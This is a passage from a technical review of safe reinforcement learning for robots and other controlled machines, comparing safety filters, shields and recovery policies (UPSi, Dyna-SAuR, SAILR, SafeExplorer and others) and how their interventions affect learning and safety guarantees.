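F is the factor by which a deviation from the plan grows or shrinks in one step, including the effect of any feedback. √ε·σ is the largest possible noise, and e bounds the error from treating a nonlinear system as linear near the plan. When e = 0, the calculation is the same as in the earlier example of a predictive filter with feedback.

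Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these ranges contain every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes that, within the certain set, the networks have negligible bias and do not underestimate the noise. It also requires known bounds on how quickly the dynamics and noise change from state to state. Under further assumptions about the terminal set and the growth of the ranges, a valid plan always exists.

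The engineer supplies the first backup, a controller that keeps the system in a small safe region and collects the initial data there. UPSi then enlarges the terminal set by adding states from which it has found valid plans.

The experiments used a simpler version without these guarantees. It left out the feedback and the term e, and checked certainty only along the centre of the plan. For the drone, the predicted ranges contained only 40% of the probability in the model's forecast. The terminal set was a simple shape fitted around earlier successful states. Wabersich and Zeilinger's justification for such a shape holds only for linear systems. If UPSi finds no plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, and when that runs out, it applies the learner's unfiltered input.

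#### More interventions and fewer failures

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested UPSi on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum without entering a forbidden arc, moving a cart one metre while keeping a pole within 24 degrees of upright, and flying a drone up half a metre while keeping roll and pitch within 10 degrees. They compared UPSi with two learners that had no filter and with XMPSC, a filter that Gronauer and colleagues published in 2024. XMPSC also uses an ensemble but does not require certainty.

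| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Intervention rate in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Intervention rate in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Computing time per plan, UPSi | 0.04–0.1 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

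Over eight runs per task, UPSi earned returns similar to those of the other methods and failed less often than XMPSC, especially on the cart-pole and the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues plot the failures as curves but don't give counts. They suspect that XMPSC plans through regions where its model is wrong, which would explain why it both approves more inputs and fails more often. Similarly, in one of Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor flights, an overconfident model produced a safe set that was too large.

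The drone's intervention rate of at least 81% counts every change, however small, and UPSi changes the input as little as possible, so the learner may still have had a meaningful influence. UPSi is not yet usable on a real drone, which can't wait ten seconds for each input.

### Dyna-SAuR: learning the filter as well

UPSi has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) moves this computation into training. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains one neural network as the control policy and another as the filter.

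At each state, the filter network draws a boundary through the range of possible inputs. Inputs on one side pass unchanged, and the filter replaces any other input with the nearest permitted one. The network describes the boundary by a vector v with a length between 0 and 1. An input a, with every component between −1 and 1, is permitted if

wᵀa ≥ b, where w = v/‖v‖₂ and b = (2‖v‖₂ − 1)‖w‖₁.

The direction of v determines which side the filter permits, and its length determines how strict the filter is. With a single input, the length is the share of the range that the filter blocks. For v = 0.7, b is 0.4, so the filter blocks inputs from −1 to 0.4.

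Eisele and colleagues needed this compact description to learn a reliable filter. When they let the network choose w and b directly, as an earlier method had done, the network did not learn one.

#### Training inside the model

The filter learns entirely in simulations with the ensemble, so its mistakes break nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the system stays within its limits and the model stays certain. Leaving either region ends the simulation with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the value γ = 0.99 used here. A simulation that lasts T steps therefore has a return of

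100 · (1 − 2 · 0.99ᵀ).

This is −100 for an immediate failure, about 0 for 69 steps and 73 for 200 steps. A second term penalises the length of v, so the filter learns to block no more than it needs to. Without this term, the return was lower on both tasks described below. The filter remained safe on a cart-pole but allowed more failures on a simulated walking robot.

Dyna-SAuR measures certainty by the entropy of the part of the prediction that remains unknown for lack of data. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the entropy is ½ ln(2πe·s²), so an upper limit on entropy also limits s. Dyna-SAuR also ends a simulation when the uncertainty accumulated over many steps becomes too large, but does not count this as a failure.

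Dyna-SAuR has no separate backup policy and stores no plan. The filter has to learn from simulated failures which states the system can still recover from, and block inputs that would lead to any other state. Eisele and colleagues define the ideal filter precisely but do not prove that training finds it, and the system has no other protection if the filter network is wrong.

#### How the permitted region grows

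In each round, Dyna-SAuR trains the model on all data so far, trains a filter in the model, and then lets the filtered learner take 40,000 steps in the real environment. The new data enlarge the certain set, which allows a less restrictive filter in the next round. The filter leaves enough freedom near the edge of the certain set for the model to improve, whereas interventions on De Buysscher and colleagues' quadrotor removed the excitation and made the model worse.

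The effect was clearest in a cart-pole task whose goal lay far from the initial data. The certain set had to expand before the learner could reach the goal, and the return rose gradually over the rounds. The system failed at most once in each of ten runs. Eisele and colleagues show the certain set growing but report no intervention rates, so their results do not establish how quickly the filter became less restrictive.

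The second task was Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six inputs. It had to walk without leaning too far and keep its height within a fixed range. The return was good from early on but then stopped improving, and the certain set grew less than in the cart-pole task. Eisele and colleagues regard the difficulty of expanding this set in systems with many variables as a limitation of their method.

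On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of three other methods:

- PPO-Lagrangian limits failures only on average. Dyna-SAuR earned a higher return on the cart-pole and a similar one on Walker.
- DH-RL learns a filter through interaction with the environment rather than a learned model. Dyna-SAuR earned a higher return on the cart-pole.
- Infoprop-Dyna uses a similar model without a filter. It earned the highest return on both tasks.

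#### The cost of the initial data

These counts leave out the data that Dyna-SAuR needs before it starts. Eisele and colleagues first collected 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and four million for Walker, where the total equals 100 rounds of later learning. They collected this data without safety constraints, using a stabilising controller with added noise and applying a random input instead of the controller's at every second step.

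The comparison between methods is still reasonable, because PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL received the same number of uncounted steps and Infoprop-Dyna received the same data. But on a real robot, the four million steps may be the most dangerous part of the process. Recorded data from an existing controller could replace them if the data covered enough different inputs. Walker needs so much data because the filter has to evaluate half of a six-dimensional input range at each state, and the model must be accurate throughout that half.

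### Recovery-based shielding: a fixed backup with a learned model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli keep an explicit backup policy, a linear feedback law that brings the system towards a resting state. They learn the dynamics with one Gaussian process per state variable, without starting from a rough model. The engineer must also supply a set around the resting state that the system never leaves under the backup. For the most complex task, the feedback law came from a linearised version of the simulator, so the dynamics were not entirely unknown.

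Before applying the learner's input to the machine, the shield predicts one step with the learner's policy followed by up to N steps with the backup. It represents the uncertain state as a normal distribution. Passing this distribution through a Gaussian process gives one that is no longer normal, so the shield replaces the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. It then uses each distribution to calculate an ellipsoid that should contain the true state. If all ellipsoids lie within the limits and the last one lies in the backup's set, the shield applies the learner's input; otherwise, the backup acts.

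This is the Model Predictive Shielding rule with an allowance for uncertainty, so it has the weakness that Kim and colleagues found. It may stop a safe manoeuvre because the backup would fail halfway through.

#### The safety bound

If each check is wrong with probability at most εₜ, a run of T steps fails with probability at most T·εₜ. With εₜ = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is 90%. Goodall and Belardinelli list this figure for their longest task and 98% for a 200-step cart-pole task. Both figures match εₜ = 10⁻⁴, but their results table gives 10⁻⁵, which would guarantee 99% and 99.8%.

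The proof assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated, that the dynamics are smooth enough, and that the real distributions are close to normal. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the last assumption broadly held in most of their tasks.

Another problem is that Goodall and Belardinelli take the radius of the ellipsoids from a one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. This radius is correct for a single straight limit at a single moment. But a normally distributed state with four components, as in the cart-pole, lies outside such an ellipsoid about 0.8% of the time, which is 80 times the tolerance. The stated bound is therefore too optimistic for several limits and many predicted steps unless the radius is larger.

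#### Perfect safety and a robot that stands still

At the end of training, the shielded system was safe in every evaluation on all ten tasks. The following table shows four of these tasks, with returns and safety probabilities averaged over five runs. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS) had an exact model and no noise. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no model, and they limited failures only on average.

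| Task | Recovery-based shielding | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with target speed | 31 (100% safe) | 65 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91 (100%) | 81 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Second obstacle course | 23 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the learner never had control, and the robot collected 1,000 points for standing through 1,000 steps.

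Goodall and Belardinelli blame the quality of the backup policy and the small size of the set it can certify. The baseline results support this explanation, since DMPS also scored exactly 1,000 despite its perfect model. A better model would probably not have reduced the interventions in this case.

Early in training, the shield allowed violations because the Gaussian processes were not yet well calibrated. The proof assumes calibration, so it does not cover this phase, although Pollack's definition of safe learning does.

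### Seeking uncertainty within a cautious limit

UPSi and Dyna-SAuR keep the system away from states where the model is uncertain. The set of states they treat as certain grows only if the learner happens to collect useful data near the set's boundary, which may be why Walker's progress stalled. Eisele and colleagues suggest deliberately exploring the regions where the model is uncertain.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) do this in *ActSafe*. Their learner is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. From all the models that fit the data, it takes the most favourable prediction of reward and the least favourable prediction of harm. Suppose that harm has a numerical cost, that the total cost of an episode must stay below 10, and that a model gives these ranges for three policies:

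| Policy | Predicted return | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to 52 | 3 to 4 |
| B | 30 to 90 | 2 to 8 |
| C | 40 to 120 | 5 to 15 |

A learner that avoided uncertainty would choose policy A. The optimistic learner chooses B because its reward could be as high as 90 and its cost would be at most 8. Policy C could bring a higher reward, but its cost might exceed the limit of 10. Data from B may narrow the predictions for C, and if C's highest possible cost falls below the limit, the learner can try C next.

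The guarantee in *ActSafe* requires a calibrated model, sufficiently smooth dynamics and a policy already known to be safe. Under these conditions, the learner stays safe with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. Safety here means that the expected cost of an episode stays within a limit. Eisele and colleagues consider such limits too weak for tasks in which a single violation can be catastrophic.

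*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a cautious prior policy as the backup. This policy can come from recorded data or a simulator, and it may perform poorly as long as it is safe. The learner explores optimistically and switches to the prior policy when a pessimistic prediction shows that continuing might break the safety limit.

Suppose the limit is again 10, the cost so far is 6, and the model predicts that the prior policy would add between 1 and 3 if it took over now. The worst-case total is 9, so the learner can continue. If the model is less certain and gives a range from 1 to 5, the worst-case total is 11 and the prior policy should already have taken over. The wider range causes an earlier intervention even if the prior policy's true cost is the same.

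The method has a proof of safety throughout learning and a bound on regret, both of which assume a calibrated model and a safe prior policy. A policy from a simulator may not be safe on the real machine because the simulator's model may be wrong.

### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

All of these methods can fail if the model is wrong but appears certain. A small example shows how this can happen in an ensemble. Suppose the real system is

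x' = 1.2x + 0.5x³ + u,

with |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.4. The engineer has 1,000 readings with |x| ≤ 0.3 and a noise of 0.01. Each of five models fits a straight line to its own random resample of this data. Because x³ is tiny in this range, the lines fit well and are almost identical.

At x = 0.9, the models predict 1.10 + u and differ from each other by only about 0.002. The true next state is 1.44 + u, so the error is about 200 times the disagreement. UPSi's certainty measure would be about 0.97, above 0.9. The models predict that full correction brings the state back to 0.70, but it actually leads to 1.04, which is beyond the limit.

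Frauenknecht and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the networks are flexible enough to represent the real system. The predictions of flexible networks usually spread out more away from their training data than those of straight-line fits do. But the networks in an ensemble share their data, architecture and training method, so they can also share their errors. The UPSi proof assumes there are no such shared errors within the certain set, and disagreement between the networks alone cannot reveal them.

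#### What the calibration checks cover

Eisele and colleagues tested their certainty measure on the cart-pole. They compared predictions by the models from the first five rounds of one run with the true next states, using two grids of 6,561 states each and 32 random inputs per state. Every tested state-input pair in the certain set had a prediction error below 0.01. The model was accurate over a much larger region than the certain set, so the measure was conservative.

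This is the strongest calibration evidence among the three systems, but it covers only a small part of the state space. On one grid the pole was upright and at rest, and on the other the cart was at rest in the centre. Neither grid includes states in which the cart moves quickly while the pole leans, which the task also requires. The test covered predictions one step ahead, but the filter depends on predictions over many steps, and small errors can add up. Walker was not tested this way, although its model is much harder to learn.

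Frauenknecht and colleagues tested their predicted ranges on a cart-pole, using an ensemble trained on plenty of data. All 100,000 paths they simulated from one starting state stayed within the ranges. The test used the full calculation with known noise and smoothness bounds and assumed that the model was inside the certain set. It therefore supports the calculation of the ranges but does not show that the certain set excludes inaccurate predictions.

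A Gaussian process with a common kernel would not repeat the five straight lines' mistake in the same way, because its uncertainty grows away from its data. But the program has to estimate the kernel's length scale from the data, and the early violations in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments suggest that a Gaussian process can be poorly calibrated when data are scarce.

A learner that seeks uncertainty might also miss such errors, because it goes where the models disagree. It would discover an error that the models share only if it visited the state for another reason. Dyna-SAuR could then correct its certain set, since in every round it retrains the model on all the data so far and trains a new filter. UPSi's theory, however, assumes that the certain set never shrinks, and its terminal set can keep states that an earlier model wrongly approved.

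## How interventions change what the controller learns

A filter decides which inputs reach the machine, so it shapes the data the learner uses to improve its policy. Earlier sections mainly covered how this affects estimates of the model's unknown constants. It also affects the policy, because some of the data comes from inputs the policy did not generate.

### What the learner records

In the first worked example, the system is x' = a·x + u, with a in 1.2 ± 0.3. At x = 0.5, the filter replaces a proposed input of 0.4 with the nearest admissible input, 0.05. If the true a is 1.2, the state moves to 0.65.

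The record can now include either the proposed input or the executed one. A program that estimates a has to use the executed input, which gives (0.65 − 0.05)/0.5 = 1.2. The proposed input would give (0.65 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.5, far outside the range. For training the policy, the right choice depends on the algorithm. On-policy learners, such as Pollack and van Kampen's critic, cannot treat the filter's inputs as their own.

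Every proposal between 0.05 and 0.4 leads to the same state and the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. At this state it affects 44% of the input range, where the learner cannot tell whether its proposal was slightly or far too large.

The learner also gets no data from states beyond the filter's boundary. This matters little for a model with one unknown constant, but more for a neural network that estimates future rewards. If the filter later becomes less restrictive, the network's first estimates for the newly allowed states are guesses.

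Finally, the policy may come to depend on the filter. Proposing 0.4 earns the same reward as proposing 0.05, so training does not move the policy away from 0.4. This is harmless while the filter is active, but without it, and with a true a of 1.5, the next state would be 1.15, outside the limit.

### Treating the filter as part of the environment

The simplest remedy leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The program stores the input the learner proposed, even when the filter replaced it, together with the state that followed, as if an input of 0.4 had moved the machine to 0.65. All the data then come from the learner's own policy, acting in an environment that includes the filter.

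*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* presents a theorem that safety filtering does not reduce performance in the long run if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter always keeps the system inside the largest safe set and changes an input only if it would take the system out of that set.

The perfect filter leaves a safe policy's inputs unchanged, so the policy earns the same return with or without the filter. The filter also turns any policy the learner finds into a safe one. The best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. If the learner finds a policy within ε of this return in the filtered environment, that policy and the filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

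The theorem also requires every run to start in the largest safe set, the rewards to be bounded, and the system, rewards and filter to stay the same over time. The learning algorithm must converge on ordinary problems of this kind.

The experiments used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard test tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. Both filters used a learned fallback policy. The rollout-based filter simulated this policy after each proposed input, much like Model Predictive Shielding, and treated a stopped car as safe. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe.

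The comparisons were two learners without a filter. One used soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, and each of its episodes ended if it committed a violation. The other used CPO, which limits violations only on average. Each method ran five times, for 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations on either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than with no filter. Learners with either filter matched or exceeded the final return of the unfiltered learners. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter improved fastest and reached the highest return, possibly because fast driving often leads into the wall and blocking those attempts leaves more time for useful ones. The effect was smaller on Goal, where the direct route is often clear.

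### When the filter is conservative

The rollout-based filter used the simulator for its predictions, so these experiments did not test a filter with uncertain constants. Such a filter is conservative, so it does not meet the theorem's definition of a perfect filter.

The example system shows how this can hurt performance. Suppose the learner's task is to hold the state at 0.9, with a penalty of (x − 0.9)² at each step, and the true a is 1.2. Holding a positive state x requires the predicted next state to equal x, so the filter's condition becomes x + d·x ≤ r.

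| d | Highest state the filter lets the system hold | Lowest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.081 |

At d = 0.1, the filter is already conservative, but the best policy never needs the inputs the filter blocks. At d = 0.3, training cannot bring the average cost below 0.081. The system can briefly go above 0.62, but must then come back down by more than it gained.

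A weaker version of the theorem still holds if the filter is perfect for the whole range of a, meaning it blocks only inputs that would be unsafe for some value in the range. The learner can then match the best policy that is safe for every possible a. But that policy also has an average cost of at least 0.081, so comparing the learner with it doesn't show how much the uncertainty raises the cost.

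In this case the loss can be temporary. At 0.62, a centred reading with an error of 0.05 narrows the range to about ± 0.08, and a filter with this range lets the system hold 0.9. But updating the filter breaks the condition that it must not change over time. It also makes stored data outdated, because at x = 0.5 a proposal of 0.4 used to lead to 0.65 and now leads to 0.96. If the filter stops changing, the theorem applies from then on, provided the learner no longer relies on the old data.

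The theorem does not cover learning speed, which the paper leaves to future work. Filtering sped up learning on Circle but slowed it in Fisac and colleagues' first quadrotor flight. A filter can therefore leave the best achievable policy unchanged and still delay collecting the data needed to find it.

### Penalising interventions

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the correction, a proposal of 0.4 at x = 0.5 is penalized seven times as much as one of 0.1, so the reward indicates which way to change the proposal. A fixed penalty is the same for both. Markgraf and Althoff found in 2023 that proportional penalties often produced better policies than fixed penalties or none. Markgraf and colleagues report that Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on real quadrotors in 2025.

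Markgraf and colleagues also compare training with the filter as part of the environment, as above, and training with it as the last layer of the policy network. In the second approach, the learner calculates how each corrected action depends on the proposed one. Action aliasing harms learning more in this case, because within the blocked range the correction cancels any change to the proposed action, so the calculated slope is zero. With a suitable penalty, the second approach matched or outperformed the first on a range of tasks.

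The size of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried several fixed penalties on a simulated robot that had to reach buttons. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the filter intervened. At 0.1, the robot learned to put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its task performance dropped sharply.

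#### SAILR's rule and its bounds

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, combine a penalty with a rule for when to intervene. Their method, SAILR, estimates Q(x, u), the probability of a failure if the system applies u now and follows the backup policy afterwards, with later failures counting for less. Q(x, backup) is the same estimate if the backup takes over immediately. The backup intervenes if

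Q(x, u) − Q(x, backup) > η.

This difference is called an advantage, which measures how much an input changes the expected outcome compared with following a given policy. Suppose the estimates are 31% for the learner's input and 30% for the backup. With η = 0.02, the learner keeps control, because the backup would lower the estimate by only one percentage point. A rule that intervened whenever Q(x, u) exceeded 5% would block the learner here for almost no gain in safety.

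For training purposes, an intervention ends the run. The record stops at the learner's proposed input, which receives a penalty, and omits the backup's later actions, so the data come only from the learner's own policy.

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the final policy when it runs without the filter. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of 1, and a learner that gets within ε of the best return in the penalised problem:

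lost return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

failure probability ≤ Q₀ + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

P is the probability that the rule would at some point override the best safe policy, again with later steps counting for less. Q₀ is the backup's estimated failure probability at the start, and σ allows for errors in Q that make inputs look too safe.

The first bound limits how much return the policy can lose because of a conservative filter. With γ = 0.99, the return can be at most 100. The policy loses at most 2 points plus ε if P is 1%, and at most 20 plus ε if P is 10%. If P is zero, the loss is at most ε, as in the theorem about perfect filters. But the bound can be very loose. In the example with a target of 0.9 and d = 0.3, the filter overrides the best policy at its second step when the system starts at 0. P is then 0.98, so the bound exceeds the largest possible return.

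The second bound is uninformative for some of the settings in the experiments. On one task, Wagener and colleagues used η = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, so η/(1 − γ) is 20, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The evidence for safety on that task therefore has to come from the simulations.

#### The half-cheetah and the point robot

That task used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. The robot earned a reward for forward speed and had to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained learning methods it was compared with. With a backup that planned 16 steps ahead, the final policy was also safe without the filter.

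A simpler rule that checked only the next step allowed no violations during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe when Wagener and colleagues ran it without the rule. They suspect that the rule blocked every input in some states. The learner can't avoid the penalty in such a state, but it may still go there if it earns enough reward on the way. Zero violations during training therefore don't show that a policy has learned to be safe.

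Wagener and colleagues also varied the penalty on the half-cheetah. Larger penalties led to lower returns, but the policies were safer without the filter and the robot learned to be safe earlier in training. The paper plots these trends without listing the values. They are consistent with the bounds. With a penalty of size R, the last term of the safety bound becomes ε/R, while the bound on lost return grows by P for each unit added to R.

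In a second task, a point robot had to follow a circular path, with braking as its backup. The model assumed half the robot's true mass, so it predicted braking twice as strong as it really was. When Q counted only actual violations, violations increased during training and the robot's return fell. There were far fewer violations when the cost started to rise before the robot reached the limit. The added caution compensated for the model's error, much as margins do in a predictive safety filter.

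### Changing risky inputs early

Penalties discourage interventions in general, but some interventions are more disruptive than others. A robot that stops abruptly may disturb the people around it and needs time to start moving again. Thumm and colleagues try to change risky inputs before such a stop becomes necessary.

In this set-up, each of the learner's inputs stays active for several time steps. At every step, a safety shield checks whether the robot could take one more step and still complete a failsafe manoeuvre, such as a full stop. If not, the robot carries out the last manoeuvre that passed the check. This keeps the robot safe, but the manoeuvre can interrupt an input partway through.

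Thumm and colleagues therefore add a longer check at the start. It asks whether the robot could follow the input for its whole duration and then stop safely, whatever the obstacles do within their assumed limits. If the answer is no, one of two methods changes the input:

- Proactive replacement draws random inputs and uses the first one that passes the longer check.
- Proactive projection looks for a nearby destination. It finds how far the robot can move in a straight line towards its intended end point without meeting an obstacle, and plans a path to that point.

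If neither works, the robot applies a neutral input, such as zero. The original shield stays active throughout, so the longer check does not have to guarantee safety.

Thumm and colleagues tested both methods on standard simulation tasks and on a task in which a robot arm worked next to a person. They report that the policies performed well, with no safety violations and few failsafe interventions. Replacing the learner's input is still an intervention, however, so the method reduces emergency stops rather than interventions overall. It could even increase the total, because the longer check rejects inputs that the shield might have let through. Random replacements probably give the learner more varied data than emergency stops do.

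### Correcting the gradient for mixed control

The last remedy allows frequent interventions and changes how the learner's updates are calculated. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies walking robots with a recovery policy that takes over when the robot's height or tilt leaves a chosen region. The learner resumes control once the robot is back in the region.

The learner uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm. It estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's weights θ to increase the return. With mixed control, Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the correct gradient is the average over many runs of

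(sum of ∇log π_θ(u | x) over the steps inside the region) × (return of the whole run),

where π_θ(u | x) is the probability that the policy chooses u in state x. The probability of a run is a product of factors, and only those for the learner's own choices depend on θ. The recovery policy's choices therefore disappear from the first bracket. Their consequences stay in the return, so the learner can still find out that a careless step led to a fall.

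Importance sampling, a standard alternative, weights each step by the learner's probability of choosing the executed input divided by the recovery policy's. This ratio is undefined if the recovery policy is deterministic. When Daneshmand and colleagues used a version with capped weights, the reward on one robot was 40% lower.

The formula holds only if the state alone determines when the recovery policy takes over. Most filters in earlier sections respond to the proposed input, so the chance of an intervention depends on θ. Leaving out the steps where these filters intervene would remove the signal that a proposal was too risky. It is better to treat such a filter as part of the environment and keep every proposal in the calculation.

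SafeExplorer also grows the region during training, so the learner gradually takes on more difficult states. When the recovery policy takes over, the program calculates the value of that state from what happened next instead of using the critic's estimate. The learner imitates the recovery policy's control inputs, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

#### Falls during training

Daneshmand and colleagues ran ten trials on each of three simulated robots: the half-cheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the commercial four-legged robot Go1.

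| | Half-cheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with PPO alone | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Reduction if training the recovery policy counts too | 21 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer's reward matched or exceeded PPO's on all three robots. The last row is the fairer measure if an engineer has to train the recovery policy for a single project, while the higher figures apply if one already exists.

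The gradient correction alone does not explain these results. With only this correction, the half-cheetah's reward was 1,982, the lowest of any variant that used the recovery policy. Adding the calculated values raised it to 3,870 in five trials, but ten trials of the same variant averaged 2,608. Imitating successful recoveries then added about 2,500 points on Ant and 1,000 on Go1. The variant without any of the three changes had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as the full method.

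Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the final policies without the recovery policy. On Ant, SafeExplorer earned 3,124 points with 90 falls, compared with 299 points and 939 falls for PPO. The Go1 policy performed worse without its recovery policy, which was still controlling about 5% of steps late in training. Daneshmand and colleagues intend the recovery policy to stay active permanently.

A poor recovery policy can be worse than having none. On another walking robot, inadequate recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

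### What an intervention rate measures

A low intervention rate can come from a good policy, an overly cautious policy or a filter that is too permissive. In the example system, a policy that keeps the state at 0 never triggers the filter, but the controller learns nothing about a. The robot that Thumm and colleagues trained with a penalty of 0.1 was also overly cautious. The filter for the point robot with the wrong mass was too permissive and allowed inputs that led to violations.

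A policy can also depend heavily on a filter that rarely intervenes. Suppose the learner's policy leaves the permitted region after 50 steps, and a recovery policy brings it back within two. The recovery policy then controls at most 2 of every 52 steps, or less than 4%. Without the recovery policy, a learner that never returned would spend 95% of a 1,000-step run outside the region. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of steps under recovery control from the share the learner would spend outside the region by itself. Only the first can be observed while the recovery policy is active.

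Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, considered the intervention rate as a sign that a controller and its filter no longer match after a change to the machine. They trained five controllers to steer a simulated vehicle past ten obstacles. The vehicle had a mass of 1 and maximum braking and acceleration forces of 2. They then changed one of these constants at a time and ran each controller for 100 episodes per setting.

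The filter required the distance to each obstacle to be at least the braking distance, m·v²/(2F), where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the braking force. At a speed of 2, this distance is 1 for the original vehicle and 2 if the braking force is halved, so a filter that still uses the old constants acts too late. Collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle, and updating the filter's constants eliminated them in every setting.

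With weak brakes, the updated filter intervened more often because the vehicle needed more room to stop. The intervention rate also rose when the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, but the reward and the share of runs that reached the goal stayed similar or improved. An alarm based only on the intervention rate would have been false in those cases. The median reward per episode was a better indicator of degraded performance. Stolz and colleagues still recommend combining several measures, because a learner can earn reward in unintended ways.

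High rates are equally ambiguous. Pandya and Liu's information-seeking robot triggered its filter more often than a neutral one, but learned more about how the human reacted. A study that reports an intervention rate should state whether it counts time steps or episodes, and whether the figure comes from training or from a later test. Several other figures help to interpret it:

| Figure | What it helps to distinguish |
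|---|---|
| Violations of the real limits | a good policy from a lax filter |
| Reward and task success | a good policy from a timid one |
| Average size of the corrections | small adjustments from complete takeovers |
| Length of each intervention | brief corrections from long backup manoeuvres |
| Safety and reward without the filter | a policy that has learned to be safe from one that depends on the filter |
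| Share of blocked inputs that were actually safe | conservatism from necessary interventions |
| Information about each unknown constant in the executed data | useful exploration from repetitive movement |

Tests without the filter usually require simulation. Checking whether the filter blocked inputs that were actually safe usually does too, because it requires knowing the true constants and the true safe set.
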